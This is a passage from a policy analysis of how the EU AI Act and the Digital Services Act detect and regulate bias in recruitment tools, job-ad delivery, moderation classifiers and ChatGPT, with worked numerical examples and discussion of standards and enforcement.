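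Next comes the conformity assessment. For the CV scorer it consists of three checks under Annex VI, and the provider carries out all of them itself:

- the quality management system meets Article 17;
- the technical documentation shows that the tool meets the Act's requirements;
- the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after the sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in a public EU database. The database entry includes the instructions for use, so a rejected applicant could look up the provider's stated accuracy but not the test reports. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years.

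Some other systems need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, such as emotion recognition (point 1) | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
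| AI in a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

According to a recital of the Act, the reasons for this division are that professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety and that the risks in Annex III are different. The recital limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", and Article 43 lets the Commission extend it to other uses later.

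A notified body reviews the provider's file, and it can get access to the training and testing data and run its own tests if the provider's evidence doesn't satisfy it. Recruitment tools therefore get neither outside review nor outside testing. Oddly, a biometrics company must use a notified body until there are suitable standards or specifications to apply, while a recruitment company assesses itself whether or not they exist.

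### When 0.90 becomes 0.70

The CV company tests its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool selects 300 men (30%) and 270 women (27%), a ratio of 0.90. Because this is above its threshold of 0.85, the company declares the tool compliant.

A year later, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a large employer. The tool selects 300 men and 210 women, so the ratio has fallen to 0.70, although the software has not changed. The ratio fell because the tool selects 30% of applicants without a career break and 15% of those with one, and more of the women who applied to this employer had taken a break. For simplicity, the example assumes that no men in either group had taken one.

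| | Test set: women selected | In use: women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Without a career break | 240 of 800 | 120 of 400 |
| With a career break | 30 of 200 | 90 of 600 |
| All women | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

The company could have discovered this before the sale by splitting the test results by whether people had taken a career break. Its test was also too small to show that the tool met the company's own threshold. With 1,000 people in each group, the result is consistent with any true ratio between about 0.78 and 1.03.

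Several people might notice the change, under different articles.

| Who | Duty or right | How the problem can escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, before the sale | Test the tool and examine the data (Articles 9 and 10) | The test set has too few women with career breaks |
| Provider, after the sale | Collect and analyse data on the tool's performance (Article 72) | Employers send no figures by sex |
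| Employer | Monitor the tool as the instructions require, and report risks (Article 26) | The instructions don't mention selection rates |
| Market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products | Investigate a suspected risk (Article 79) | Nobody complains |
| Rejected applicant | Learn that the employer used the tool, and ask what part it played (Articles 26 and 86) | One rejection reveals nothing about the rates |

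The provider has the main responsibility after the sale. Article 72 requires it to collect performance data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints isn't enough. But the data come largely from employers, and the Act doesn't expressly require a private employer to count the selected applicants by sex. If the provider's instructions don't ask for this count, an employer can follow them fully and still miss a bias against one sex.

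The provider should therefore request the number of applicants and the number selected, by sex, for each job every few months. It has to write a monitoring plan anyway, as part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, and could easily include a table for these numbers.

Small employers usually have too few applicants to establish a gap in selection rates on their own. If an employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants selected 30 men and 21 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Ten such employers together would have clear evidence, but only the provider can combine their figures. It should first compare men and women within each job, because women may have applied more often for jobs with few vacancies.

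Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think the tool no longer meets the requirements must correct, disable or withdraw it and inform the employers who use it. A breach of EU equality law also counts as a "serious incident", which the provider must report to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A ratio of 0.70 doesn't by itself prove a breach, because EU law has no numerical threshold for discrimination. A cautious provider would report the ratio anyway, but another might argue that it has nothing to report until a court rules.

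The fall in the ratio doesn't trigger a new conformity assessment. Article 43 requires one only after a substantial modification of the system, and here only the applicants have changed. A provider that rebuilds the model to fix the problem may well have to repeat the assessment.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The company can calculate these rates under ordinary data protection rules, because sex isn't among the "special categories" of personal data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are. The new Article 4a allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet six conditions:

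- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough;
- technical measures limit any reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
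- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

Providers of high-risk systems already had this permission in the original Act. The amendment extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. A recital explains that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and mentions tools that assess applications for public permits. Article 4a expressly does not require the newly covered providers and deployers to look for bias, though Article 10 still requires providers of high-risk systems to do so.

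An employer may therefore check whether the CV scorer disadvantages disabled applicants, but Article 4a doesn't require it to. If it does check, the ban on sharing the data makes cooperation harder because, read literally, it prevents the employer from sending the provider a list of applicants with their disabilities. The employer could calculate the selection rates itself and send only the totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals.

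Nobody has defined what "strictly necessary" means in practice. In June 2025 the working group on the data and bias standards was leaving the permission out of its drafts. Davenport, who leads the group, explained that it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and that the committee lacked the specific knowledge to standardise such phrases. Article 4a also doesn't guarantee that the data will be available, since applicants may refuse to state their ethnic origin.

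### Tools already on the market

The Act applies to high-risk systems that are on the market before 2 December 2027 only once their design changes significantly. According to a recital of the amending law, a system's market date is the day the provider first lawfully sold a unit of that type and model. If the CV company sells one copy in November 2027, it can sell the same version to hundreds of new employers in 2030 without a conformity assessment. The exemption covers deployers too, so those employers wouldn't have to monitor the tool under Article 26. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030.

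Legislators had a reason to exempt older systems. Providers may have lost or never documented the training data for some of them, and reconstructing it would be expensive or impossible. Equality and data protection law still apply to these systems.

But the exemption gives providers a reason to leave bias alone, because a company that redesigns its model to remove a bias may lose the exemption. The amendment doesn't specify how large a change has to be to end the exemption, or whether retraining the same model on newer applications counts as a change of design. The Commission could reduce this incentive by stating in its guidelines that a correction limited to reducing bias doesn't end the exemption. Until then, employers who buy a tool in 2028 should ask the provider whether the tool has been through a conformity assessment.

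### The unfinished standard on bias

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, but the European Commission's request for the standards makes clear that this applies only to the requirements that standard covers.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

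CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). A company that follows it can presume its procedures satisfy Article 17. But a company with excellent procedures can still sell a biased tool, so following the standard doesn't show whether the CV scorer treats women fairly.

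The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the design of the algorithm, which is wider than the wording of Article 10(2)(f), which concerns data sets. The scope also includes bias that the provider and deployer don't want "according to their specification of the AI system". That would be too narrow as the only test, because equality law also protects applicants from bias that a company doesn't mind.

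An outline from June 2025, which Davenport published, gives a better idea of the contents:

- how bias appears in data sets and systems, with examples;
- requirements for managing bias, linked to risk management and quality management;
- a process for assessing bias in data sets, and measures of bias;
- methods for reducing bias in raw data and in the labels that people attach to them;
- methods for reducing the impact of any bias in the data.

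Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside "Measures of bias", and the contents may have changed since. Neither the outline nor DIN's summary mentions a threshold for acceptable bias, but the standard could still include one. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* explains that, under the separate draft on risk management, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the bias standard takes the same approach, the CV company will still have to choose between 0.85 and 0.75 itself.

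National members and stakeholders can comment on draft standards during a public enquiry. The German enquiry on the risk management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026). A formal vote normally follows, but to save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip it after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the enquiry will then be left for the next version. If prEN 18283 takes this route, a serious mistake that an equality body finds in the draft could remain in the first edition. The Commission also has to review the standard before it can cite it in the Official Journal. These steps could all be finished before December 2027, but providers must comply with Article 10 whether or not they are.

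### Criticism and defence

Critics object most often to self-assessment. In the example, the same company set the threshold, chose the test set and judged the result, and it made a serious mistake while acting in good faith. A notified body might have asked how the tool treated women with career breaks, or it might have approved the tool after checking only that the result of 0.90 exceeded the threshold of 0.85. Some of the first compliance audits under the Digital Services Act checked only that a setting existed, which suggests that outside assessors don't automatically test what matters. Extending notified-body assessment to recruitment tools would be worthwhile mainly if the bodies ran their own tests, as the AI Act already allows.

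The lack of a prescribed fairness metric is probably the more serious gap. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 men in the test set and 360 of the 1,000 women are qualified, and the tool selects 300 of the qualified men, 270 of the qualified women and nobody else. The selection rates are then equal among qualified applicants (75% for each sex) but differ among all applicants (30% of men and 27% of women). The provider can choose the measure that suits it, and may base "qualified" on old hiring decisions that were themselves biased.

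A single compulsory threshold would cause other problems. A limit of 0.80 would sometimes, by chance, fail a fair tool used by a small employer, and it would make little sense for a system with a different purpose, such as recognising emotions. It would be better for the standard to require certain figures without setting a pass mark. For recruitment, these could be the selection and error rates for each group, with the number of people tested. Authorities could then compare tools, and providers would have to defend a poor result instead of picking another measure.

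Critics also doubt that standards organisations should decide questions about fundamental rights. *Standardised bias?* raises concerns about whether the process is feasible and legitimate. On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). As the European Ombudsman summarises it, the complaint behind the inquiry was that the public can't see who sits on the committee, whose interests they represent or what the minutes contain, and that big technology companies prevail. The drafts can also be expensive to read, with DIN selling the one on risk management from €173.40.

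According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission answered that it reviews every harmonised standard before publishing the reference. This review is a safeguard, but it comes at the end, when rejecting a standard means further delay. The presumption of conformity also applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected job applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination, and a judge doesn't have to accept that a tool is fair just because its maker followed a standard. The objection to secrecy is stronger than the objection to technical experts, since somebody has to work out how to measure bias in a data set, while publishing the members' names and the minutes would take little effort.

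The best argument for conformity assessment is that it can prevent harm. A company that makes a CV-screening tool has the training data and the model. It can compare results for applicants with and without career breaks, retrain the model and repeat the test before any real applicant loses an interview. An outside researcher would have to send hundreds of invented CVs to employers after the tool was in use, and might never learn which part of the CV affected the result.

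The documentation is also useful, but only if someone requests it. Market surveillance authorities can demand it, along with the data sets. Equality bodies can obtain it under Article 77, but since the amendment they must request it through the market surveillance authority. That authority must respond "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed deadline. If the documents are insufficient, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

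In the Dutch case on Facebook job advertisements, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had to rely on a campaign group's experiments and on what Meta chose to disclose. An equality body investigating the CV scorer could start with the provider's signed test reports. If the reports contain no selection rates for women and men, it can ask how the provider examined the tool for discrimination without them.

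## The two laws applied to the same system

The table compares the study designs for DSA risks with the conformity assessment of a recruitment tool.

| | Study designs for DSA risks | Conformity assessment of a recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A live service, including its algorithms, its interface and users' reactions | The tool, its data and documentation, and the provider's quality management |
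| Timing | Usually after launch | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification |
| Investigator | Users, journalists, researchers, compliance auditors, the Commission or the platform | The provider |
| Access | Anything from an ordinary account to internal systems | Everything the provider holds, but often little about how employers use the tool |
| Benchmark | A comparison that the investigator chooses, such as a matched account | The Act's requirements, with metrics and thresholds that the provider sets |
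| Publication | Researchers usually publish methods and results; platforms publish edited risk assessments and audit reports | A database entry with the instructions for use, but not the test reports |
| Consequences of a bad result | None automatically; it can lead to a negative audit conclusion or a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The provider must fix the tool before selling it, or correct or withdraw it afterwards; the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

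The different benchmarks can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose an employer's recruiters used to select women at 0.65 times the rate for men, and a new tool raises this to 0.80. The tool improves on the recruiters' ratio but fails a threshold of 0.85. An employer who looked only at the improvement might never ask why there is still a gap.

### Four systems

| System | Special DSA duties | High-risk under the AI Act | How to find a bias that arises in use | How to find a bias from the training data |
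|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-ad delivery on a very large platform | Yes | Probably | Paired advertisements, or the platform's delivery records | The provider's examination of its data, if the system is high-risk |
| CV-screening tool sold to employers | No | Yes | The provider's monitoring after the sale | The tests and data checks behind the conformity assessment |
| A very large platform's moderation classifier | Yes | No | Moderation records that include users' reports | Tests on labelled posts, or matched pairs of posts |
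| ChatGPT | From January 2027, at least for search | Depends on how OpenAI presents it | Matched questions with search switched on | Matched questions with search switched off |

### Is ad delivery "intended" for recruitment?

The DSA covers the delivery of job advertisements on Facebook because a very large platform must consider its advertising systems when it assesses the risk of discrimination. Whether the delivery system is also high-risk under point 4 of Annex III to the AI Act depends on how "intended" is interpreted. That point covers systems intended for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", but Meta uses the same system to deliver other advertisements, such as those for shoes.

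The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

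One of the draft's examples closely resembles Facebook's system. In it, advertisers on a social network supply criteria such as age or professional background, and the software uses data about people's browsing and characteristics to identify and prioritise an audience. The European Commission classes this software as high-risk because it affects who learns about a vacancy. In the Utrecht example, the garage selected all adults, and the platform then prioritised among them by favouring Tom over Anna. The platform can't use the AI Act's exception for systems without significant risk, because predicting clicks from personal data is profiling.

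In the general part of the draft, the European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for a wide range of uses and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's marketing promotes the same use. This addresses an objection Meta could raise, that its system delivers advertisements of every kind.

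This reading arguably goes too far. A general writing assistant could become high-risk because its maker forgot to exclude credit scoring, even though the Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider specifies. The Commission may still narrow the passage. A narrower reading would probably change little for job advertisements, because Meta has separate targeting rules for them in Europe and so can hardly claim that it never intended to deliver them.

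The draft leaves out two kinds of advertising that could be just as skewed. One is employer branding, which promotes a company without mentioning a specific vacancy. The other is contextual placement, such as showing an advertisement for a mechanic's job next to every video about car repair, whoever is watching. If 85% of those viewers are men, 85% of the people who see the advertisement will be men too. The Commission excludes contextual placement because anyone who visits the page can see the advertisement. Anna would see it if she watched such videos, whereas a system that profiles her might never show it to her.

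If the system is high-risk, Meta has to examine its training data, including past clicks. It might find that the model predicts fewer clicks from women because the platform rarely showed them such jobs in the years the data covers. But delivery can be unfair even if the model is fair. Suppose the platform predicts the same click rate for Tom and Anna, so the garage's advertisement is worth 0.07 for both. If a cosmetics company's advertisement is worth 0.09 for Anna and 0.02 for Tom, only Tom sees the job. Testing the click predictions would not reveal this gap, but running a pair of advertisements on the live platform could.

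The Commission would treat several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a platform shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by assessing the click predictor alone. Its tests should run the whole auction, with realistic rival bids. Platforms may not have to do this soon, because the exemption for older systems also covers delivery systems.

### A CV-screening tool

Only the AI Act applies to the company that sells the CV scorer, which doesn't run an online platform. The European Commission treats human involvement as a safeguard that high-risk systems need, so the scorer remains high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

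The conformity assessment can find a bias that the tool learned from old hiring decisions, but it can miss one that appears when the applicants change, as in the example where the ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.70 after the sale.

Outsiders have no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40 for such a tool. They could send employers matched applications with and without a career break, but by the usual sample-size formula they would need about 900 of each to detect a fall in interview invitations from 20% to 15%. They would also struggle to separate the tool's influence from the recruiters'. An employer with a licence could run the same CVs through the tool in an afternoon without taking up recruiters' time, so the provider's instructions should allow such tests and explain how to do them.

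Both laws would apply if the tool were part of a designated platform, for example if LinkedIn ranked candidates for recruiters inside its network.

### A moderation classifier

Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which the European Commission regards as exhaustive. A platform therefore doesn't need a conformity assessment to introduce a program that deletes millions of posts. The list does include systems intended to influence voters, and the draft guidelines give the optimised delivery of political advertisements as an example. But a classifier that wrongly deletes one party's posts isn't intended to influence votes, and the Commission considers the actual result immaterial for this category. Article 34 of the DSA covers the classifier because the article concerns actual and foreseeable effects.

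Very large platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. Arabic isn't one of these languages, so the charity that suspects a bias against Arabic posts couldn't look up a figure for them and would need its matched pairs or the platform's records.

Matched pairs can reveal a bias from the training data. For example, a classifier may mistake harmless Moroccan slang for abuse because few of the people who labelled its examples knew the dialect. But matched pairs may miss a bias that comes from users. Suppose the classifier takes account of users' reports, and wrongly deletes 2% of unreported harmless posts and 12% of reported ones, whatever the language. In the test data, users have reported a tenth of the posts in each language, so the error rate is 3% for both.

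Then an organised group starts reporting Arabic posts until half of them have a report. The classifier now deletes 7% of harmless Arabic posts and still deletes 3% of harmless German ones. The charity's test posts wouldn't show the problem unless the group happened to find and report them. An auditor could discover it in the moderation records, or by adding false reports to posts in a test environment.

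The duty to assess the risk of discrimination comes from the DSA, but the AI Act can still help a platform meet it. To check whether a classifier treats Muslims' posts differently, the platform may need data on religion, which Article 4a of the AI Act lets it use.

### ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience, and that many conversations involve no search.

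The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the service's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess under Article 34. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to cover the model's training data, because the data influence which information users see and how reliable it is.

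A researcher could test both functions with one experiment by asking ChatGPT hundreds of times, in new conversations, which jobs to apply for in Utrecht. The CV is always the same, but half the requests come from "Tom" and half from "Anna". Suppose identical groups of requests differ by less than one percentage point.

| | Technical jobs suggested to Tom | Technical jobs suggested to Anna | Gap |
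|---|---|---|---|
| Search switched off | 36% | 32% | 4 points |
| Search switched on | 40% | 28% | 12 points |

The gap without search comes from the model and the instructions that OpenAI gives it. The other eight points arise when ChatGPT searches, perhaps because it writes different queries for Anna or picks different results. The DSA clearly covers the answers with search, but it covers those without it only if the chat function counts as a related system. OpenAI should assess both kinds of answer, because a bias in the model can also influence the searches.

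Researchers can run the experiment with ordinary accounts, but they can't use it to study real users' conversations, which aren't public. For those, they need volunteers or the vetted route under Article 40(4). Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But the coordinators hadn't approved any application by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch was probably still waiting for approval. Article 34 lists media pluralism among the fundamental rights at risk, so a similar study of ChatGPT could examine which publishers it cites.

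OpenAI also announced in the summer of 2026 that companies could advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to include the advertising system in its risk assessment and keep a public archive of the advertisements. If employers advertise vacancies there, the question about Facebook's delivery system will arise for ChatGPT too.

Under the AI Act, whether ChatGPT is high-risk depends on how it is used. The European Commission places tools that candidates use to find suitable vacancies outside the recruitment category because employers don't control them, so Tom and Anna's requests would not make ChatGPT high-risk. Using it to rank applicants for an employer would make it high-risk, unless OpenAI clearly and consistently excludes this use.

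The AI Act also covers the model behind ChatGPT, as a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can perform many different tasks. Its developer must document the training data and, where applicable, the methods for detecting identifiable biases. This is less than a conformity assessment, because the developer doesn't have to show that the model passes a test for bias.

### How the laws are joined

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union rewrote Article 75(1) to make the Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act on two groups of systems. Point (b) covers AI systems that are very large platforms or are part of one, so the Office would supervise both ChatGPT and Facebook's job-ad delivery. Point (a) covers most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. An AI company that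 sold a CV scorer based on its own model would answer to the Office even if it didn't run a platform.

The Office supervises the companies that provide these systems, but not outside customers that use them. If an employer counts as a deployer of the advertising system, a national authority supervises the employer. National authorities can ask the Office to investigate a provider, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will.

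Recital 32 of the amendment calls the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems in very large platforms. If the Commission's DSA staff examine Meta's assessment of job advertisements, they can ask the AI Office about any risk assessment under the AI Act. The Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI systems and models built into very large platforms are subject to the DSA's risk management framework, so the corresponding AI Act duties should be presumed fulfilled unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge in the models. For ChatGPT, this presumption could spare OpenAI a second assessment of how its model affects elections through search answers. The presumption makes little sense for risks that arise when other companies build the same model into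 their own products, because OpenAI's DSA assessment concerns ChatGPT.

Neither recital exempts a high-risk system from conformity assessment, because a recital can't cancel a duty in the articles, and no article exempts platforms. If ad delivery is high-risk, Meta should expect to complete both procedures. Where the AI Act requires an outside assessment of a system that the AI Office supervises, the Office is responsible for the assessment but must have a notified body carry it out.

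The amendment also restricts how officials share evidence. Under recital 32, they may use information from one regime to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The new Article 75a(8) is stricter: information that the AI Office collects under its new powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, and the article doesn't mention consent.

Suppose a compliance auditor finds that a platform shows women far fewer technical jobs than men, and the details appear only in the confidential report to the Commission. The AI Office can't use that report against the platform without the platform's agreement. It can demand the underlying data, but first it has to know there is something to ask for. The restriction protects companies from handing over documents for one purpose and being fined for another, but a company has little reason to agree when the evidence is damaging. The Commission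 should therefore have the auditor's main measurements published wherever they reveal no trade secrets, so that officials enforcing either law can read them.

### Less duplication, or less testing?

The argument for starting with the DSA is partly practical. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) warn that very large platforms may face simultaneous risk assessments under both laws. They accept that many of the EU's digital rules are reasonable individually, but find that together the rules often create duplicate or unclear requirements. They recommend joint guidance from regulators and mutual recognition of assessments.

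They also doubt that conventional product checks suit human rights, which are harder to assess than qualities such as electrical safety. This favours the DSA for job advertisements, because the unfairness may come from the auction rather than from a defective component. A yearly assessment of the whole service can cover rival advertisers, users' reactions and moderation.

A DSA assessment can be formally complete without any figures on bias. The DSA doesn't require a platform to examine its training data, set a threshold in advance or report accuracy for each group. The 2024 checks on advertising with sensitive data, for example, covered only what advertisers could request. If the Commission accepted such an audit in place of the AI Act's tests, perhaps nobody would examine the model's training data for bias.

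The best way to reduce duplication is to share evidence rather than drop tests. Meta's engineers could take one set of measurements, such as women's and men's chances of seeing each type of job, and use it in both the company's DSA risk assessment and its AI Act technical documentation. The two documents would still be meant to cover different questions.

### Outside studies as evidence after the sale

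Article 72 of the AI Act allows providers to collect data on a system's performance from deployers or from "other sources", so an independent study can become part of a provider's monitoring. If researchers found that a platform showed two equivalent jobs to different audiences, the provider would have good reason to check its own records and repeat the test.

Such a study is useful to the provider only if the provider can trace the result to a version of the system. Researchers should record the dates, audience settings, budget, noise baseline and all tests that found no gap. The provider should respond with its own figures on predictions and rival bids.

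Providers may prefer to ignore unfavourable findings, but researchers can also complain to the authority. For systems in very large platforms, the AI Office can act on a complaint even before it opens a formal investigation. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. A university team appointed this way could repeat its own experiment with internal data. The restriction on sharing information shouldn't prevent the Office from reading a published study, since anyone can read it.

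This works less well for CV scorers, which outsiders can't easily test. A single employer's result may also reflect its applicants more than the software. The Commission could help by using its monitoring template, due by September 2027, to ask providers to list outside studies and explain how they responded.

### What each approach could borrow

Platforms could set a threshold before testing, as providers do under the AI Act. In its next risk assessment, a platform might commit to investigating any pair of equivalent job advertisements in which women's share differs by more than five percentage points. The platform would have to justify that number, but a compliance auditor could then check whether it had kept the commitment. Signed test reports for each important model would also show an auditor what the engineers knew before launch.

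Providers of recruitment tools could borrow a method from studies of live platforms and run matched CVs through the tool every few months at several employers. They could also run pairs of identical CVs to measure how much the results vary by chance. These tests would detect a change in the software or its settings, but not a change in who applies.

The AI Act's public database would also be more useful if it showed each tool's selection and error rates by group. Providers may worry that competitors will exploit a poor figure, but competition on fairness would be welcome. Vetted researchers could examine the more sensitive test data in a secure environment, as they are supposed to under the DSA. Legislators would have to create that right and should set a deadline shorter than 80 working days.
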